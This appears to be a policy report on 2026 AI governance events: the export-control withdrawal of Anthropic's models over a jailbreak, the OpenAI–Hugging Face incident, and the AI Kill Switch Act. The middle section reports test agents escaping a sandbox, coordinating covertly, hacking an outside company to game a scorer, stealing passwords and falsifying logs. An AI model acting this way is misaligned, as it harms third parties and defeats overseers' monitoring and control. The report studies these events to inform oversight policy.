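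Anthropic first disputed the facts. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read particular code and fix its flaws. It also said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government had described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic added that officials had known about the release in advance and, by one account, had explicitly approved it.

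Anthropic's second objection was to the standard for recalling a model. The company suspected that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that recalling a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

In the same statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that description. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported a similar power in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein. It would allow the government to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Favouritism was a concern because Anthropic was already fighting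 the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting.

The published evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow technical question. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security company chief executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

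The officials' first reaction may still have been reasonable. One of the world's largest cloud companies had warned them about a model whose developer had stressed its dangers, and they could not be sure how extensive the jailbreak was. Stopping a model while someone checks it can be sensible if the check is quick, but Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

### What customers lost and what they used instead

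Customers had almost no notice. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, and told users that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were still available (GitHub, 2026). Netlify, a web hosting company, reported early on Saturday that requests to Fable 5 through its service were failing (Pingoru, *Netlify incident*, 2026).

GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident record from another software company, has the most detail. Users who selected Fable 5 in GitLab's AI chat got an error, and enough of them did to set off alerts. Staff fixed this by removing Fable 5 from the product. GitLab had a substitute available but no automatic switch to it, so users had to choose another model by hand.

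Losing Mythos 5 may have mattered more. The order was meant to make cyberattacks less likely, but TNW (2026) reported that banks and government agencies that used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities also lost access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allied countries' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss".

The documented disruption was otherwise fairly mild, for reasons that might not apply next time. Few companies could have come to depend on a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's older models kept working. If the order had covered a model customers had used for a year, or all of Anthropic's models, many more products would have failed with nothing similar to replace them.

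These records also do not measure the harm from work left unfinished. Amazon's cloud business had advertised Fable 5 for long tasks without human intervention. An accountancy firm's agent, for example, might have been halfway through moving client files to a new system when the model stopped responding. Staff would then have had to work out which files had moved before they could safely continue with another model.

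### How the cloud companies carried it out

Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, which also sold Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to AWS (2026), Amazon's customers could reach the model through a platform that Anthropic operated or through Bedrock, Amazon's own service for running AI models. Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access on Bedrock for all users in all regions. Amazon posted its notice, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), at 9:26 p.m., 36 minutes after Anthropic's.

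This resembles the hotel group's case, in which the cloud company Birch runs the model and the developer has to ask Birch to act. Amazon acted quickly, but it had itself warned about Fable 5, so the episode is weak evidence of how a reluctant reseller would respond. The notices also show when the companies announced the withdrawal, which may differ from when the last copy stopped responding to requests.

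### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no one knows how to build.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) puts the list at roughly 100 organisations. Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first, probably because it had few users and the government could vet them.

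Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests to a model and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, found both extraordinarily strong.

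The new classifier slightly weakens Anthropic's original position, because it shows that the company could address the specific fault officials complained about. But the repair took about two weeks, so if officials did offer Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak, that was probably not a realistic option.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In the letter, quoted by Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times, he wrote that Anthropic had taken steps "in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. The company promised to restore it through the cloud companies as quickly as possible, and a developer at the Japanese firm Classmethod found it working on Bedrock the same day (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

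Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it still coordinated with the government over who else could use the model. The company also promised officials early access to its most capable future models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### What a shutdown duty would have added

A law like SB 1047 would have made little difference to the events of 12 June. Anthropic could already withdraw the models within hours, because it or its commercial partners controlled the services the models ran on. Such a law would matter more for a developer with poor records of where copies of its models run.

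Anthropic lacked a more selective way to stop its models. It could cut off a customer it knew, as it had with the foreign organisation that worried officials, and in late June it could reopen Mythos 5 to a fixed list, but it could not sort the users of a mass-market product by nationality. A duty to be able to stop a model for particular customers, countries or uses would have been more relevant here than a duty to be able to shut it down completely. Such a duty would have drawbacks, since checking nationality might mean asking millions of people for identity documents.

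Controls that check users' nationality would also make export law less useful for shutting down a model in an emergency. In June, Anthropic took the models offline for Americans too only because it could not cut off foreign users alone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. If Anthropic had had them, Fable 5 would have kept running for every American user, including any criminal who knew the jailbreak. An export order would work even less well against a model that had escaped its developer's control, because there might be no foreign user to cut off.

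The larger gap was the lack of rules for using the power. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14,409, issued ten days before Lutnick's letter arrived, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. No AI law specified what kind of jailbreak would justify a shutdown, who would check the evidence or what Anthropic had to do to get the models back. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the department's technical evaluation and its criteria for restoring access, according to Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). One of them was Ted Lieu, who is sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act. When Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

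Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that, when asked about Jassy, Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said no such review was required. He also doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

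That discretion has some merit, because a dangerous model could do a lot of harm while several departments reviewed the evidence. But a law could let an official act at once and still require the government to show the developer its evidence within days, obtain an independent review and state the conditions for restarting. Rozenshtein concluded that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress needs to supply "meaningful standards and a defined process".

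Anthropic has begun drafting one possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score very low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. The draft is meant to guide how developers respond and does not set a score at which an official could order a model withdrawn.

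## How private firms handled the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident (July 2026)

On 11 July 2026, ten days after Fable 5 went back on sale, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Officials had known which company to call in June, but this time nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents these were, and OpenAI took nine days to find out that they were its own.

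The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in a closed environment with no direct internet access. On 8 July some of the agents got out of that environment. An unreleased research model powered most of the agents responsible for what followed. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with more safeguards in place.

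METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, later investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among these.

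No person directed the attack. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also stole passwords and downloaded private code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

### The warnings OpenAI had

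The main dates, from the companies' accounts and METR's, are as follows.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning its internal network | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI staff found that agents had taken over a shared internal service | They took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
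| 8 July | Agents reached the internet | Nobody noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
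| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part in the attack | Two members of Congress asked for a briefing ten days later |

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. When the monitoring tool raised an alert a month later, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were leaving each other messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Their decision is easier to understand because agents in a hacking test will set off security alarms, so staff had an innocent explanation for the alert.

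Agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. On 5 July, staff investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI revoked the agents' passwords, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and told the company that makes the software. It restarted the tests two days later, and agents were on the internet within about a day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages were. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

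### How Hugging Face stopped the attack, and how the companies traced it

A language model that Hugging Face uses to sort its security alerts first identified the break-in. The attack began on a Saturday, and the company had cut off the agents' access by Monday 13 July. It fixed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. It also changed its alert system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that alerts reached staff too slowly that weekend.

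Hugging Face deserves most of the credit for ending the attack on its systems, but it may have been lucky. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped running at the same time early on 12 July. METR does not know why. The attack was already weakening when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Nobody had stopped the tests at OpenAI, and agents there gained further access to the company's own systems on 19 July.

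Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack's more than 17,000 recorded actions with other companies' commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Hugging Face could depend on that copy because nobody else could switch it off.

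Hugging Face still did not know who was behind the attack when it announced the incident on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual activity in its internal systems, and investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel the passwords. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it already had, and that OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same attack.

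Perez counts a four-day delay in tracing the source, starting from Hugging Face's announcement. The delay was about a week from when Hugging Face cut off the agents, and nine days from the start of the attack. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This is true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect that alert with the attack.

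The remaining details came out over the next five weeks. On 28 July OpenAI said that its agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that one victim was a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, whose chief technology officer confirmed the break-in the same day. At a security conference in August, OpenAI described the outage of early July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The technical report of 26 August disclosed the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

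### What government bodies did

Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack before it told the public. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI discovered what its agents had done. Neither company's account describes what the FBI did with the information. A day after OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

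The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian computer networks, does not appear in either account. OpenAI's report names the outside organisations that helped it respond, including METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike, and none is a government body. Agencies may have done more in private, but on the public record, private companies detected, contained, traced and announced the attack without direction from any official.

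Officials and legislators became more visible afterwards. On 22 July a White House official said that the federal team that tests frontier models could "certainly benefit" from more resources but that hiring was difficult (Whitford, 2026, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*). On 31 July the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, they expressed concern that the company "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" and did not mention any action by CISA or the FBI (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

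Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This was the first publicly known demand with legal force, and it came six weeks after the attack ended.

The government was focused on which models OpenAI released, and in late July OpenAI was seeking its approval to release a powerful new model. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien note in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that no federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or incidents involving them. They want the government to clarify that the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14,409 covers models as soon as a company starts using them internally.

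### Whether any law required a report

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the incident to any AI regulator. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a federal reporting duty, was only a bill. New York's RAISE Act had not taken effect. California's SB 53 was in force, but an official from the state office that receives incident reports told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

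Legal researchers Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). In their view, only the category for a model that deceives its developer could apply, because the others require death, injury or enormous damage.

That category excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought this exclusion arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether agents would attack a real company. They were less sure about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

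METR's report later supplied much of that evidence. Agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained some false entries. The ones METR noticed were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately used. METR's findings still make the case for deception considerably stronger than it looked in July, though a lawyer could argue about whether a test scorer counts as a developer's "controls or monitoring". METR published them 16 days after the California official spoke, so the official may not have taken them into account.

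The hardest requirement to satisfy is that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, which is far from a catastrophe. But hundreds of agents cooperated to break into a company unrelated to their test, and a United Nations scientific panel called the incident an early warning of one route to loss of human control. A regulator could reasonably treat that as evidence of increased risk. However, the law requires the developer to make this judgment first, and the developer has reasons to decide that the risk is low.

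Even if SB 53 had applied, it would not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a report under the 15-day deadline would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company announced the link publicly. The discovery of 5 July would have been more useful to report, if it had qualified, but California's deadline for that would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on about 8 July, three days before the attack began, but the office receiving the report could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing.

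OpenAI's voluntary report runs to 38 pages and covers many of the questions Arnold and Llerena listed in July, including how the company detected the activity and what warnings it had missed. A compulsory report might have contained little more than a date and a short summary, but OpenAI chose what to include in its voluntary report and when to publish it. Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, and to give agencies the power to investigate. They would let a company send a simple notice during an emergency and provide details later. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

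### What companies miss in their own tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Meta disclosed a similar breakout around the same time.

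Anthropic found four incidents in 141,000 transcripts, a very low rate, and could have chosen not to disclose them. But it apparently did not recognise the evidence it already had until a competitor's incident gave it a reason to look. The rise from three incidents to four also suggests that its first search missed one. A regulator that relied on companies to report what they noticed would not have heard about any of these incidents before the search.

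OpenAI's weakness was somewhat different. Its monitoring tool worked on 27 June and its staff investigated promptly, but they misjudged what they found, and the team that had seen similar behaviour in May was not deciding whether to stop the test. Better detection alone might not have been enough. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who can decide to pause a test.

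Delangue told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and that he was not sure why frontier developers did not do it. OpenAI did monitor the reasoning of some agents, but it concentrated on those writing code for its staff and paid less attention to research tests. It has since extended the monitoring and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is easier to design a system to catch an attack after studying how it happened. Reading the logs also takes a lot of work. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

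Outsiders still have few ways to check how well OpenAI detected and handled the incident. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which covered the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the company's own response. The investigators spent six days on site, were not paid apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and could publish their conclusions subject to OpenAI's right to remove confidential information. They say that OpenAI was forthcoming and that they disclosed any important removals. Their report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did during the attack, but the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI to learn who at the company knew what, and when.

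### What an off switch would have changed

OpenAI could already stop its tests. It effectively did so on 5 July by taking the shared service offline, and it chose to restart them on 7 July. If it had waited until someone understood what the agents had been doing, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened that week. A shutdown duty like SB 1047's would probably not have changed the decision to restart, because the bill let developers set their own conditions for a shutdown.

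OpenAI's new procedures deal with this problem more directly. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered the alert. The company can change these internal rules, but they are more specific than anything SB 1047 required.

A better off switch would have made the most difference after 19 July. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the first alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets belonging to OpenAI and created a new administrator account for themselves. Staff spent some of those hours investigating, which no switch can eliminate, but OpenAI also lacked a tool for halting every test of a given type across the company and was still building one in late August.

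Shutting down the research model itself took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work using that family of models had stopped, and on 25 July OpenAI ended training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. OpenAI controlled all these copies, and SB 1047's full-shutdown clause was meant to make companies prepare for this sort of task. An up-to-date list of copies and a practised procedure could have saved several days. That would have protected OpenAI and perhaps other companies, but the agents had already lost their access to Hugging Face on 13 July.

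Even a reliable off switch would not have helped Hugging Face during the attack. Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was involved, so it could not ask OpenAI to use one, and OpenAI did not know that it had anything to stop. An official with the power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to name in the order. Hugging Face could only defend its own systems, much as the bank in the hotel group's case could block payments but could not stop the purchasing agent.

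Finding the source sooner would have required combining the two companies' evidence. OpenAI's agents had left stolen Hugging Face passwords in their files, and Hugging Face found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation, though it is unclear when. The companies compared this evidence only on 20 July, after OpenAI had found the passwords itself. Someone with authority over both companies could have asked frontier developers to search their logs as soon as Hugging Face reported the attack. The FBI had that report, but neither company's account mentions such a request.

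## The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause (July to December 2026)

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their systems, as SB 1047 would have done. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order those companies to stop their systems.

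*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the break-in and the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models. But the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. The break-in may have sped up the bill's introduction, but it is very unlikely to have shaped the wording, which fits the incident badly.

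### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to third parties, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Act covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Because the test uses the market price, a developer with its own data centres could not avoid coverage by showing that it had paid less.

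The threshold otherwise has the same weakness as SB 1047's, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 probably cost less than $100 million to train. The bill might still cover some of them, because the cost of "developing" a system could include experiments and abandoned training runs.

Unlike SB 1047, the bill lets officials correct the cost threshold. The Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. For each update, the Secretary would have to consider what the systems can do, how companies release their weights, whether a company's work could advance AI capabilities relevant to national security, and the burden on small businesses. A Secretary who disliked the law could presumably use this power to make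 it cover fewer companies or systems.

The revenue test could leave new systems uncovered. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If each system had to pass the test separately, Anthropic would have had no duties for Fable 5 until January 2027. A developer that replaced its models every few months might then retire each one before any duty applied.

The text supports a broader reading, though. It requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and whether a technology is covered depends only on its computing cost. A company that qualified through an older product would therefore have to be able to stop all its expensive systems, including unreleased ones. OpenAI and Anthropic would very probably qualify this way. But a start-up could spend $1 billion on its first model, sell it to millions of people and have no duties until the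 following January.

The bill is unlikely to affect ordinary business customers. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reads it in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* as aimed at frontier developers and the companies that build the first products on their models. She notes that this is still broader than the state laws, which mostly cover only developers. Few companies would reach the $500 million threshold, and the bill exempts those that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

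Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but the bill does not expressly exempt them. A company that published a model's weights and also earned $500 million by hosting that model would seem to meet every test, and would have to be able to shut down its own service.

### The four abilities

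CISA would write the detailed rules, which would have to require each company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference
- terminate users' access
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky
- shut down the system.

The abilities overlap but are not interchangeable. If a company only terminates users' access, its own researchers can keep using the model. If it stops inference, nobody can use the model. The bill does not specify what shutting down a system requires beyond that. It might mean ending training or taking every stored copy out of service, both of which OpenAI had to consider in July. SB 1047 at least defined a full shutdown to include training and derivative models.

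The power to suspend a single account or pattern of use is the most useful addition. A company could cut off one runaway purchasing agent, or every request that relied on a particular jailbreak, and leave the service running for everyone else. The risks that justify suspension include violations of the law or of the company's terms of service, so the company could act without expecting a disaster.

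When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" for when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident. Its measures include slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving customers' operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

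Slowing a system can give people much more time to respond. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed almost 13 hours to gain control of several groups of its machines. If the attack's speed had depended entirely on how fast the models answered, slowing the models to a tenth of their speed would have made this take more than five days.

But the Secretary only has to "consider" these measures and could issue rules that omit them. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which a court could enforce, but nothing expressly requires the Secretary to try a milder measure first. The text is therefore looser than Lieu (2026) suggested in *AI is already too powerful*, where he summarised his bill as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do".

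### Where "deployment corrections" came from

The unusual phrase "deployment corrections" predates the bill. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, used it for the steps a developer can take when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) used it again. The bill and the sponsors' announcement do not credit the 2023 paper, so the evidence for a link is the shared phrase and the similarity between the bill's measures and the paper's.

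| O'Brien and colleagues | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|
| Restrict particular users | Suspend an account, user or pattern of use |
| Limit how often people can use the model | Slow inference, or limit users' access or computing power |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Disable or restrict a capability |
| Restrict uses, such as high-stakes applications | No separate measure |
| Shut down the model | Suspend or shut down the system |
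| Agree on fallback systems with customers | Move dependent operations to a backup or earlier version |

The paper shows how these measures might work together. In one imagined case, a company raises the hourly limit on customers' requests, and people start using its model to run agents that destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying the attackers and tightening its controls before lifting the limit again.

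O'Brien and colleagues also explained why companies might hesitate to withdraw a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers could have come to depend on them. Withdrawing an established model would break customers' products and might drive those customers to a competitor. This is a good argument for a legal duty, because without one a cautious company could lose business to less cautious competitors.

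The paper advises developers to prepare by setting thresholds for acting, deciding who has the authority to act, training staff to follow the plan, and making arrangements with the cloud companies that run their models. The bill omits most of this preparation. One option the paper gives is to keep a withdrawn model offline until an independent review approves its return. The paper leaves open who should make the final decision to restrict a model, whereas the bill gives that decision to the Secretary when an incident has occurred.

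### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds, all of which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system, or interference with one
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
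- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario.

The sabotage need not come from the AI. An employee who blocked a lawful shutdown would also cause a covered incident.

A **loss-of-control scenario** is one in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

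This definition sets no minimum level of harm. Lieu's article describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April 2026 and later said it should have checked first. If the agent ran on a covered system, this was quite possibly a loss-of-control scenario, because it acted without permission when the stakes were high. The proportionality rule should prevent the Secretary from shutting down a model used by millions of people over one deleted database, but the developer would still have to report the incident.

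The number of such reports could grow quickly. Suppose a developer's agents handle ten million tasks a day and pursue an unintended goal in one task in a million. The developer would have to file ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year, and an official would have to pick out the dangerous incidents. CISA could not easily fix this by rule. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would determine which incidents the bill covers, but the bill's text provides only for CISA to update the definitions of companies and systems.

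The bill lets officials act early when an AI system misbehaves on its own, but the threshold for human misuse is much higher, so they would usually have to wait longer to act. If criminals used a model to attack a bank, the attack would generally count only once it had killed 10 people or done $100 million of damage. A person's theft of a model's weights would not count at all, although SB 1047 treated it as a safety incident.

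### From the incident to the courts

The procedure runs as follows.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Secretary updates the definitions and issues rules on shutdown capability | 90 days after enactment, then every year |
| Secretary publishes voluntary standards for shutting down a system | 180 days after enactment |
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Secretary determines that an incident has occurred and issues an order | None |
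| Company preserves the weights and activity records, notifies users and confirms that it has carried out the order | "As soon as practicable" |
| CISA verifies compliance, for example by audit or on-site inspection | None |
| Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order | None |
| Company petitions the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary decides the petition | Five days after the petition |
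| Company asks a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. The order would stay in force while the company's petition was pending, and the petition would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. These rules favour speed, which is sensible in an emergency. But the official who issued the order would also be the first to review it, and could reject a petition against a mistaken order by doing nothing.

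The requirement to preserve the weights and records is valuable because a company in a hurry might delete a dangerous model or wipe the machines it ran on, and investigators could never find out what went wrong. The duty to notify users would help customers, who had almost no warning in June, but the notice could arrive after the system had stopped.

The emergency power has no separate start date, so it would apparently apply from the day the bill became law, up to 90 days before any rule required companies to be able to obey an order. The voluntary standards could come 90 days after the rules, so companies might have to build their shutdown systems before seeing the government's advice on building them.

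Officials could give an order and check the result, but they could not shut down a model themselves. As the German broadcaster DW points out, the Act would still rely on the cooperation of private companies.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would count

The attack fits the definition of a loss-of-control scenario well, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company. The false entries that METR found in some transcripts might also count as concealment. But the definitions of a covered incident and of loss of control both exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing".

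OpenAI said the attack happened "during an internal evaluation", and it could argue that everything its agents did was part of a structured test. The government could reply that anything the agents did outside the test environment was not part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were neither controlled by OpenAI nor simulated. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase even if the attack was not red-teaming.

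The government has the better argument. The exclusion lets developers provoke bad behaviour safely and learn from it, and an attack on an outside company doesn't serve that purpose. But a company that has 15 days to decide whether to report itself could reasonably choose the interpretation that doesn't require a report. The same doubt would apply to the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after OpenAI's, since their models also broke into other organisations during tests. An added sentence limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment could remove the doubt.

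Broadband Breakfast also notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the main model in the attack. This obstacle seems less serious, because on the broader reading of the coverage rules, OpenAI would qualify through its commercial products and its unreleased models would be covered too. Some of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

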